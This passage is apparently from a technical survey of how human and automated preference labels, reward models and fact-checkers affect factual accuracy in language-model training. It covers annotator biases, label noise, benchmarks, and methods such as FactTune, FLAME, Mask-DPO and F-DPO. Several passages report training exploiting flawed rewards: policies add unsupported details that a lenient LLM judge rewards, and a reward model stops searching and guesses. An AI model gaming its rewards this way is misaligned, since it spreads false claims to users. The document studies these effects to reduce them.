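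Lack of time probably explains part of the gap. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 to check two answers for seven types of error. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes of work.

A rough calculation shows how this affects a reward model. Suppose two answers differ only in that one contains a factual error. Annotators who notice the error choose the accurate answer, and the rest choose at random. If the crowdworkers' detection rates from the table apply, the accurate answer wins 78% of votes when the wording is cautious, 61% when it is ordinary and 54% when it is assertive. The corresponding gaps in Bradley-Terry reward are 1.29, 0.43 and 0.18. In assertive text, the 60% preference for longer answers would therefore count more than twice as much as a factual error. The real penalty for an error may be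 even smaller, because the first experiment suggests that people who notice an error often forgive it.

These figures are imprecise. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 for each instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. They also acknowledge that their own judgements are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between their counts and the crowdworkers' is too large for the sample size to explain, and it changed in the expected direction both when answers were more assertive and when they were less assertive.

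Assertive answers also received higher ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused the other. They found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without that kind of reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made Llama more assertive.

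### Later evidence on what annotators reward

Min and colleagues searched Anthropic-HH, a large public collection of human choices between chatbot answers, for labels that favour longer answers or answers that flatter or agree with the user. They used influence functions, which estimate how a reward model's loss on a trusted set of examples would change if one training pair counted slightly more. If a pair makes the model worse at recognising concise, helpful answers, its label probably rewards length. People re-examined 100 of the flagged labels and judged 47 wrong. This shows that such mistakes occur in data that developers use, but it does not give an error rate for the whole collection, because the method had picked out suspicious labels.

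Other work seems to contradict the finding that facts have little effect on ratings. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of preference data in which annotators' ratings of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their ratings of its overall quality. This may be because trained annotators care a great deal about correctness, but the misplaced answers in the 2023 experiment suggest that annotators who like an answer also assume it is correct. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent check of the facts.

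The bias toward length is also less uniform than it looks in averages. Zhang and colleagues found that people most often cast opposing votes because they wanted different amounts of detail.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

Developers usually treat a dissenting vote as noise and keep the majority's choice. To see whether this is justified, Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000), two sets of human preferences with several annotators per pair. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 such pairs in each set, then applied it to 50 new pairs from each, allowing more than one cause per pair.

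| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
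| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are differences of taste or purpose. Someone who wants a 50-word answer, for example, isn't wrong to reject a 350-word one. In the last row, however, annotators may disagree about an answer with a false statement because only some of them noticed it, or because they all noticed it and some thought it minor. In the first case, the majority may be wrong.

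A majority vote strengthens whatever most annotators lean toward. If each of five annotators independently has a 60% chance of choosing the accurate answer, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. The same increase occurs if each has a 60% chance of choosing a longer answer that contains an error. Adding annotators therefore helps when mistakes are careless slips, but makes the labels worse when most annotators tend to miss the same error.

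Keeping every vote avoids this amplification, but the Bradley-Terry model still reflects only how many people prefer an answer, not how much it matters to them. Suppose nine annotators slightly prefer the smoother of two answers about a medicine, and a tenth, a pharmacist, prefers the other because the smoother one gives a dangerous dose. The loss is lowest when the dangerous answer scores ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the other.

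Reward models also detect disagreement between people poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the average helpfulness score that HelpSteer2's annotators gave each answer. Its scores for two answers to the same prompt differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, and by 1.34 when they strongly preferred different answers.

One remedy is to train a reward model that draws many possible scores for the same answer, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) do in *Diffusion Reward Models*. The scores tend to form separate clusters where annotators disagree, and a developer can use a cautious estimate from the low end of the range as the reward. This could help with the pharmacist's case, where one vote in ten differs from the rest. It does not protect against an error that every annotator missed, because their votes then agree.

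### Estimates of label noise

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels in five public datasets are wrong. It uses Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags an item when a classifier trained on the data confidently predicts a label different from the recorded one.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
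| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic-HH) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two highest figures probably overstate the number of mistakes. The researchers' method classifies each answer separately, which suits the first three datasets because they contain graded scores for individual answers. But HH-RLHF and SHP mainly record which of two answers won. A good answer that lost to an excellent one is labeled "rejected", and a classifier given only the good answer may well predict the opposite. Cleanlab would then flag a correct label.

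Wang and colleagues report that annotators agree on only about 63% of the pairs in the same dataset, Anthropic-HH. If all pairs were equally difficult, about a quarter of labels would go against the majority opinion. That is well below 39%, and even that figure includes both mistakes and differences in taste.

SHP takes its labels from votes on Reddit comments. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in language models that grade answers, reports that five recent models matched between 58% and 61% of SHP's labels, compared with about 75% of HelpSteer2's. After the researchers reweighted the models' judgements to suit SHP, the match rose to between 68% and 70%. Reweighting would not have improved the match this much on new examples if the disagreement were pure noise, so part of what looks like error in SHP is a consistent taste that the models do not share by default.

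None of these estimates measures factual accuracy. Cleanlab does not flag a label that ranks a confident false answer above a hesitant true one if the other labels in the dataset tend to do the same.

### Testing reward models on facts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test for reward models that includes factual accuracy as a separate category. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model scores four answers, one of them correct, and passes if the correct one scores highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. If its errors were independent, a model that ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 95% of the time would pass about 86% of the time.

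The factuality set has 475 prompts from real users. The researchers collected ordinary answers from language models and answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models then independently judged the accuracy of each answer, and the researchers kept a label only if both agreed.

Another set, called Ties, has 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. If a reward model scored "red" far above "green", a policy trained on it would learn to answer "red" more often for no good reason.

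The next table shows five of the leading models in the 2025 results. The Focus set tests whether a model can distinguish relevant answers from off-topic ones.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | LLM judge | 87.2 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Reward model | 84.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
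| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 67.4 | 84.1 | 80.9 |

All the leading models listed scored between 67.4% and 87.2% on factuality. Skywork's reward model had the highest average across all categories. It almost always picked the relevant answer but failed to pick the accurate one about 15% of the time. Developers have since released stronger models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 systems, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

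A reward model that scores high on a benchmark may still not produce a good policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. The models' benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87, and the factuality set was the most predictive part. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some higher-scoring ones helped much less because they came from a different model family than the policy.

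### A factuality test without a human key

Language models labelled the factuality set, and the researchers spot-checked the labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) re-examined 20 suspicious items in this set and found that about half had wrong labels. In one of them, a user asks for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The answer labelled correct contains the objection that Venus is hot. An answer labelled wrong contains the same objection, followed by a description of what a frozen Venus might look like, as the user wanted. Ten wrong labels would be only 2% of the set, but the audit identified suspicious items partly by which answers many models preferred, so it would probably have missed an error that most models share.

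Requiring two models to agree helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of answers, and only 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on everything, and 10% of the labels are wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The error rate of agreed labels therefore lies somewhere between these extremes, and there is no human answer key to measure it against.

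### Language models as judges

A developer can skip the reward model and ask a language model to grade each answer directly, say from 0 to 10. Such LLM judges are popular partly because they predict human preferences well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But if people overlook errors in confident prose, a judge can match their choices without detecting those errors. Without documents to consult, it must also rely on what it learned in training, so it may accept a falsehood it would have written itself.

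LLM judges can also exaggerate human tastes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain answers with versions that used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five LLM judges preferred it more often, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The comparison used only 30 pairs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two models using only rewards from a general LLM judge, which rated overall quality from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of claims in long answers that the evidence did not support.

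| Model and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, other topics | 47.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 61.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 66.2% | 68.1% |

Both models show modest increases. The share of wrong answers to short questions fell slightly, from 60.6% to 58.4% for the larger model, so the harm was confined to long answers. The training also did little for general quality. The larger model's score on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares answers to everyday requests, rose only from 54.7 to 55.0, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 87.2 to 82.2.

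One example from the study suggests why. When the researchers corrected a factual error in an answer, the judge's score rose by 0.1. Suppose the same judge gives a more detailed answer a full extra point, and the policy writes four accounts of Curie's life.

| Account | Judge's score | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, accurate | 7.0 | −0.90 |
| Brief, one error | 6.9 | −1.09 |
| Detailed, accurate | 8.0 | +1.09 |
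| Detailed, one error | 7.9 | +0.90 |

The judge ranks the accurate version first within each pair, so a simple test of the judge's accuracy would not reveal a problem. But training makes the detailed account with an error more likely and the brief, accurate one less likely. If the policy responds by adding details it cannot reliably get right, it will produce more false claims.

A language model judges facts much better when it has a source to check them against. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tested judges on whether each sentence of a summary was faithful to the source document. Across four sets of summaries, Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on only 10% to 14% of sentences, although a weaker judge disagreed on up to 29%. A language model can therefore also label preference pairs for accuracy when it has reliable documents.

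## Preference data built by automatic fact-checking

An automatic fact-checker can replace human annotators by picking whichever of two accounts of Curie's life has the larger share of true claims. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to train a model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program scores each answer for truth. Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as better. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. Ten biographies of one person yield 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs without human labels.

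All the scoring happens before training starts, so researchers call the method offline. A fact-checker can therefore take minutes over each answer without delaying training.

DPO makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. If A is the better answer to prompt x and B the worse, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − ln( π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and π and π₀ are again the policy and the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 and derived this loss from the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty. The policy that maximizes that objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt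 term cancels and DPO needs no separate reward model.

When training starts, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If A becomes twice as likely and B half as likely, the bracket equals ln 4, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The scores do not appear in the formula, so a pair of accounts with precisions of 90% and 88% counts as much as a pair with 90% and 40%.

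### Scoring with and without documents

Tian and colleagues compared two scorers that both use GPT-3.5 to split an answer into claims. In FactTune-FS, a program called FactScore uses a smaller language model to check each claim against Wikipedia, and the answer's score is the share of its claims that the model judges to be supported.

FactTune-MC scores answers using the model's own confidence and no documents. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Marie Curie born?", and Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of replies in the largest group of matching replies, and the answer's score is the average over its claims. A false claim can therefore score well. If 18 of the 20 replies give 1867, the claim that Curie was born in 1865 still scores 0.9. FactTune-MC thus favours answers about things the model knows well, whether or not those answers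 are correct.

The researchers tested both scorers on short biographies of 355 well-known people and on questions about 200 common medical conditions, holding back 59 people and 50 conditions for evaluation. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: correct / wrong | Precision | Medical: correct / wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
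| Before DPO | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| FactTune-FS | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| FactTune-MC | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

FactTune-FS added correct claims and removed wrong ones on both tasks. FactTune-MC removed almost as many errors from biographies but lost a few correct claims. It is still a useful fallback for topics without a good reference text.

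Because FactScore both labelled the FactTune-FS pairs and graded the results, the model might have learned to score well on it without becoming more accurate. The researchers therefore paid people to check answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia, and found that most of the improvement was real. In these human checks, precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies, about as much as under FactScore, and by 18 points for medical answers, compared with 27 under FactScore.

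Training on the pairs also had unintended effects. GPT-4 rated answers from the FactTune-FS version of Llama 1 as less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons, and some biographies presented accurate facts out of chronological order.

### Separating factuality from helpfulness

A general chatbot must write both biographies and fiction, but ranking answers by truth makes sense only for the biographies. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) has the model sort prompts by whether they require factual answers. It also uses two reward models. One rates how well an answer follows the instruction, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other retrieves documents and computes the share of the answer's facts that are correct.

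The instruction-following ratings supply preference pairs for all kinds of prompts. For fact-seeking prompts, the answers with the highest and lowest factuality scores form an additional pair, unless their instruction-following ratings differ by more than 0.5. In the fine-tuning stage before DPO, FLAME also trains the model on its own answers to fact-seeking prompts instead of answers written by people.

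The table shows results for Llama 2 70B. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of the model trained only on general pairs, which scores 50% by definition.

| Training | Win rate | Precision, biographies | Correct / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| + general pairs | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| + factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
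| + both kinds of pairs | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| FLAME (both kinds, own answers in fine-tuning) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

General pairs made the model much more helpful but added eight wrong claims to the average biography. Factuality pairs alone reduced both errors and helpfulness. Using both kinds of pairs avoided most of that trade-off. Building factuality pairs for all prompts, instead of sorting the prompts first, lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8% and made biographies slightly more precise.

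The helpfulness result may not be robust. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained FLAME and got an even higher precision on biographies, 54.2%, but a win rate of only 37.7%. They had to use different reward models and a different judge because the originals were no longer available or had never been released, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

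FLAME relies on the model's own answers because of the results of a pilot study. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with a precision of 39.1% from memory and 55.4% with retrieved documents. DPO on pairs that ranked the retrieval-based biographies above those written from memory reduced precision to 23.5%, while DPO on pairs chosen by FactScore from the model's unaided answers raised it to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues think the retrieval-based answers contained facts the model had never learned, so it learned to make statements it could not back up from memory.

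### Learning from individual sentences

Like most rewards, a DPO label applies to the whole answer. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, and the loss includes them all. If the preferred answer has eight true sentences out of ten and the rejected answer has six out of ten, DPO rewards the two false sentences in the preferred answer and penalizes the six true ones in the rejected answer.

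*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves such sentences out of the sum. In this example, the loss would count only the eight true sentences of the better account and the four false sentences of the worse one. The other eight sentences would serve only as context for those that follow them.

A model called ANAH-v2 labelled each sentence as true or false. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. They graded the answers with ANAH-v2, which measures the share of true sentences, and with FactScore, which measures the share of true claims.

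| Training | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The ANAH-v2 scores may overstate the gains from both methods, since ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data. The gains are much smaller on FactScore, which was not used in training. On both measures, however, masking accounts for about a third of the total improvement.

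Using more varied training topics also helped. With 2,682 questions in total, the score was 69.0% when each question covered a different topic and 65.0% when there were three questions on each of 894 topics.

Gu and colleagues also tested the model on biographies, which were not in its training data. Precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Wrong claims per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Masking avoids directly penalizing true sentences in the worse answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will write as many true sentences as before.

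### Repairing existing pairs

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, started from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. To find pairs in which a better-styled answer had been preferred over a more truthful one, they had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated, then swapped the two answers wherever only the preferred one was hallucinated. They also had a language model insert plausible errors into accurate answers to create more pairs that clearly differed in truth. The final set had 45,000 pairs.

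Their method, F-DPO, also changes the loss. If the better answer is factual and the worse one is not, it subtracts a margin λ from the expression in square brackets. The researchers set λ to 100, which with β at 0.1, for example, subtracts 10 from the number inside σ. An ordinary pair starts with half of its maximum influence on the model's weights and loses influence as the policy learns to prefer the better answer. A pair with this margin keeps nearly its full influence for much longer, so differences in truth affect training more than differences in style.

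The next table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

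Plain DPO, without the swaps or the margin, made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO did better than plain DPO on every model, although Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than it started. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone reduced the rate to 3.6%, the margin alone reduced it to 3.2%, and the two together reduced it to 0.8%.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the model may have learned to avoid only the errors that this judge detects. Two checks reduce this concern. On a sample of answers, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 50.0% to 58.5% in a multiple-choice format that needs no judge. Plain DPO reduced it to 47.2%.

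The two-way label is cruder than a count of claims because it cannot distinguish an account of Curie's life with a few wrong dates from one that is invented throughout, if both count as hallucinated.

### Reward models that look facts up

The choice of scorer can matter as much as the choice of loss. Gu and colleagues ran FactTune on the same starting model and reached 56.8% by the ANAH-v2 measure, compared with 68.4% for plain DPO with ANAH-v2 labels. They attribute the gap mainly to the scorer, though the comparison favours plain DPO because ANAH-v2 both labelled its training data and graded the results. Labels can be made more reliable by combining several scorers, as *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) does for summaries, or by building a reward model that checks facts before it scores.

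*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) describes RewardAgent, a system that combines a conventional reward model with separate checks for factuality and for explicit constraints such as a word limit. A language model first selects the checks a prompt needs, and the system then adds their results to the preference score with equal weights.

To save time, the system fact-checks only the points on which two answers differ. If two accounts of Curie's life agree on her birthplace but not on the year of her second Nobel Prize, the system checks only the year. It can use a search engine or the language model's own knowledge.

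Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on pairs of answers in which one is better, so guessing would be right half the time. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the conventional reward model chose correctly only 34.6% of the time. A score that far below chance suggests that the model consistently favored some feature of the worse answers, such as their style. RewardAgent reached 60.2% when GPT-4o mini checked facts from memory. Using a search engine instead lowered the score slightly, to 59.7%, and lowered the score on another test, JudgeBench, from 68.2% to 60.7%. The researchers suggest that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading material.

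RewardAgent was also used to build DPO pairs. The policy, a version of Zephyr-7B, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. Training on pairs from the conventional reward model lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, from 54.8% to 51.6%. Training on pairs from RewardAgent, this time with small open models running the checks, raised it to 55.3%, so the factuality check helped mainly by preventing the loss.

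*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model, OpenRM, to do its own searching. OpenRM reads two long answers, searches Wikipedia or scientific papers as needed, and picks the better one. Long answers have no reference to be checked against, but OpenRM's choice can be checked when the better answer in the pair is already known. The researchers could therefore train OpenRM using GRPO with a verifiable reward.

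OpenRM is trained on pairs of answers that a language model wrote to the same question, one with a relevant document and one without. The answer written with the document is treated as better. Pairs like these harmed the policy in the FLAME pilot study, but they pose less of a risk here because OpenRM learns to compare answers, not to write them.

When Hu and colleagues rewarded only correct choices, OpenRM stopped searching and guessed. When they also rewarded appropriate searches regardless of the final choice, it searched too much. Their final reward gives credit for searches only if the choice is correct.

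OpenRM, with 7 billion parameters, chose correctly 91.3% of the time on questions about Wikipedia topics, science and medicine, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o with search tools. But the researchers built the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, so OpenRM may have learned to recognise the style of an answer written from a document. When they trained another reward model, which could not search, on the same pairs, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 68.0%. On two outside tests, OpenRM averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for a model that cannot search but was trained on about 15 times as much data.

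DPO pairs chosen by OpenRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 39.0% to 43.3% but left its accuracy on TriviaQA unchanged. One of the paper's examples suggests why searching doesn't always lead to a judgment based on facts. OpenRM searches for foreign influences on Romanian culture, finds that the results are consistent with one answer, and then prefers that answer because it is more detailed.

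### How accurate answers teach brevity

High precision is easier to reach with fewer claims, so among several answers to one prompt, the more precise ones tend to be shorter. The preference label doesn't specify which difference between two answers it was based on, so DPO can raise the probability of short answers in general. The Mask-DPO biographies are a possible example, with 48 claims in total before training and 27 after. FactTune-MC had a similar effect on Llama 1, whose biographies shrank from 26 claims to fewer than 14.

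Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by filtering the pairs. They sampled ten answers per prompt and measured the factual precision of each one. From all possible pairs, they chose the one with the largest difference in precision that met two conditions:

precision of better − precision of worse > 0.1

| 1 − length of better / length of worse | ≤ 0.1

For example, one account of Curie's life might have 300 words and a precision of 70%, a second 200 words and 95%, and a third 290 words and 85%. The first and second differ most in precision, but the filter rejects that pair because the second is 33% shorter. It accepts the first and third as a pair, with the third preferred, because their lengths differ by only 3%. The researchers dropped prompts that had no qualifying pair and ended up with about 3,700 pairs.

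They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two steps and tested it on six sets of prompts. The win rate compares each version with the starting model.

| Stage | Factual precision | Detail level | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| After fine-tuning on its most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

Precision rose by 22.8 points in total, and almost half of the gain came before DPO. The first step, which had no length filter, cut the detail level by a quarter. DPO on the filtered pairs raised it above its original level, so the filter seems to have worked. But GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers 62% of the time. Each pair contained answers of similar length, ranked by precision without regard to relevance or readability. When the same researchers trained online with a reward that included overall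 quality, they got about the same precision and a win rate above 50%.

Making the two answers in a pair identical except for the facts isolates factuality more strictly. The F-DPO pairs with inserted errors come close to this. *EAVer* (2026) applies the idea to a model that checks facts instead of writing answers. The two responses in each pair share searches and documents and differ only in the verdict on a claim. The set contains 405 corrections from "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 in the other direction, so the model cannot satisfy all the pairs by always giving the same verdict.

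### Pairs that go out of date

Offline pairs contain the errors that the model made before training. Suppose the model often gets Curie's birth year wrong at first, so many of the worse answers contain that mistake. After some training, it gives the right year but begins to invent details about her time in Warsaw. No pair contains the new error, so DPO does not train the model against it and continues to train on the birth-year mistake, which the model has already corrected.

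Gu and colleagues found that Mask-DPO reached 77.5% on their main test when the policy had written the answers in the pairs itself, but only 59.4% when the answers came from a different model, InternLM2-7B. Outdated pairs are closer to the policy's current writing than another model's answers are, but they too become less typical of what the policy would write.

A developer can refresh the data by pausing training, sampling new answers from the current policy and scoring them. Amatya and colleagues describe a 2024 method, FactAlign, that does this periodically. FactAlign labels individual answers as desirable or undesirable instead of pairing them, and sets the dividing line at the model's average score. Online training scores new answers at every step, which requires a much faster fact-checker.

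Fresh answers may matter less than this reasoning suggests. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two offline and three online methods and found no clear advantage for either group. But they used smaller training budgets than the original papers, and the methods also differed in their rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh answers.

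## Checking long answers claim by claim during training

A procedure developed in 2023 and 2024 splits a text into claims, looks for evidence on each one and counts how many the evidence supports. Online training needs faster fact-checkers, which grew out of this procedure.

Suppose the policy writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, and her courage still inspires young scientists." A language model splits this into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903". The checker retrieves short extracts from an encyclopedia or the web, and a language model judges whether they support each claim. The birthplace, the birth year and the physics prize pass. The chemistry prize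 fails because the year in the extracts is 1911. The remark about courage is an opinion, so a good splitter leaves it out. Three of the four claims are supported, so the factual precision is 75%.

### Three versions of the method

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for biographies. Its program, FactScore, splits a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. For each statement, it retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the statement is true or false. The same program labelled the FactTune-FS pairs. The researchers chose biographies because their method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a statement, that all statements matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for a biography on Wikipedia, but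 less well for an essay on the causes of a war.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extends the method to other topics by using Google Search. It also adds steps to replace vague references with names and remove claims irrelevant to the question.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) noticed that both programs extract statements that no source could confirm. SAFE, for example, extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" from a personal anecdote. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a single event or state that a reliable source could confirm, and skips opinions, advice and fiction. Its extraction model also receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. In texts by GPT-4, VeriScore found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

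| | FactScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | All | All, then drops irrelevant ones | Only checkable ones |
| Vague references | Often remain | Separate rewriting step | Resolved during extraction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | Precision | Precision and recall | Precision and recall |

SAFE and VeriScore combine precision with a rough measure of recall. If an answer has T claims, F of them supported, and K is the number expected of a complete answer, then

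P = F/T,  R = min(F/K, 1),  score = 2PR/(P + R)

In VeriScore, K is the median claim count mentioned earlier, and the cap keeps recall from exceeding 1. With K at 20, the three invented answers to the Curie prompt score 0.10 for the single sentence, 0.90 for the paragraph and 0.86 for the two pages. Most readers would rank them in the same order. With K at 40, the paragraph falls to 0.60, below the two pages, which stay at 0.86. The ranking therefore depends on how much the other models wrote.

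*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still adopts VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 doing the extraction and checking.

### Agreement with human checkers

People do not fully agree on these verdicts. When two freelancers checked the same biographies for Min and colleagues, they agreed on 96% of statements by InstructGPT, 90% by ChatGPT and 88% by PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. Song and colleagues gave three annotators 50 claims with search results, and all three agreed on 82% of the claims. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73.

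FactScore's error of less than 2 percentage points, the basis of its reputation for accuracy, is the error in a model's average score over many biographies. The next table compares it with the F1 score for finding unsupported statements. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged statements that lack support and the share of unsupported statements that get flagged. Both checkers retrieve passages from Wikipedia, and the one based on Llama also uses a second statistical test.

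| Measure | Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average score (points) | Llama 7B | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Error in average score (points) | ChatGPT | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| F1 on unsupported statements | Llama 7B | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| F1 on unsupported statements | ChatGPT | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

The Llama checker estimates the average for ChatGPT biographies almost perfectly because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happen to cancel, but it is clearly worse at judging individual statements. This is harmless for ranking a dozen models. However, a reward is used to compare four or eight answers to one prompt, and far fewer errors cancel within a single answer.

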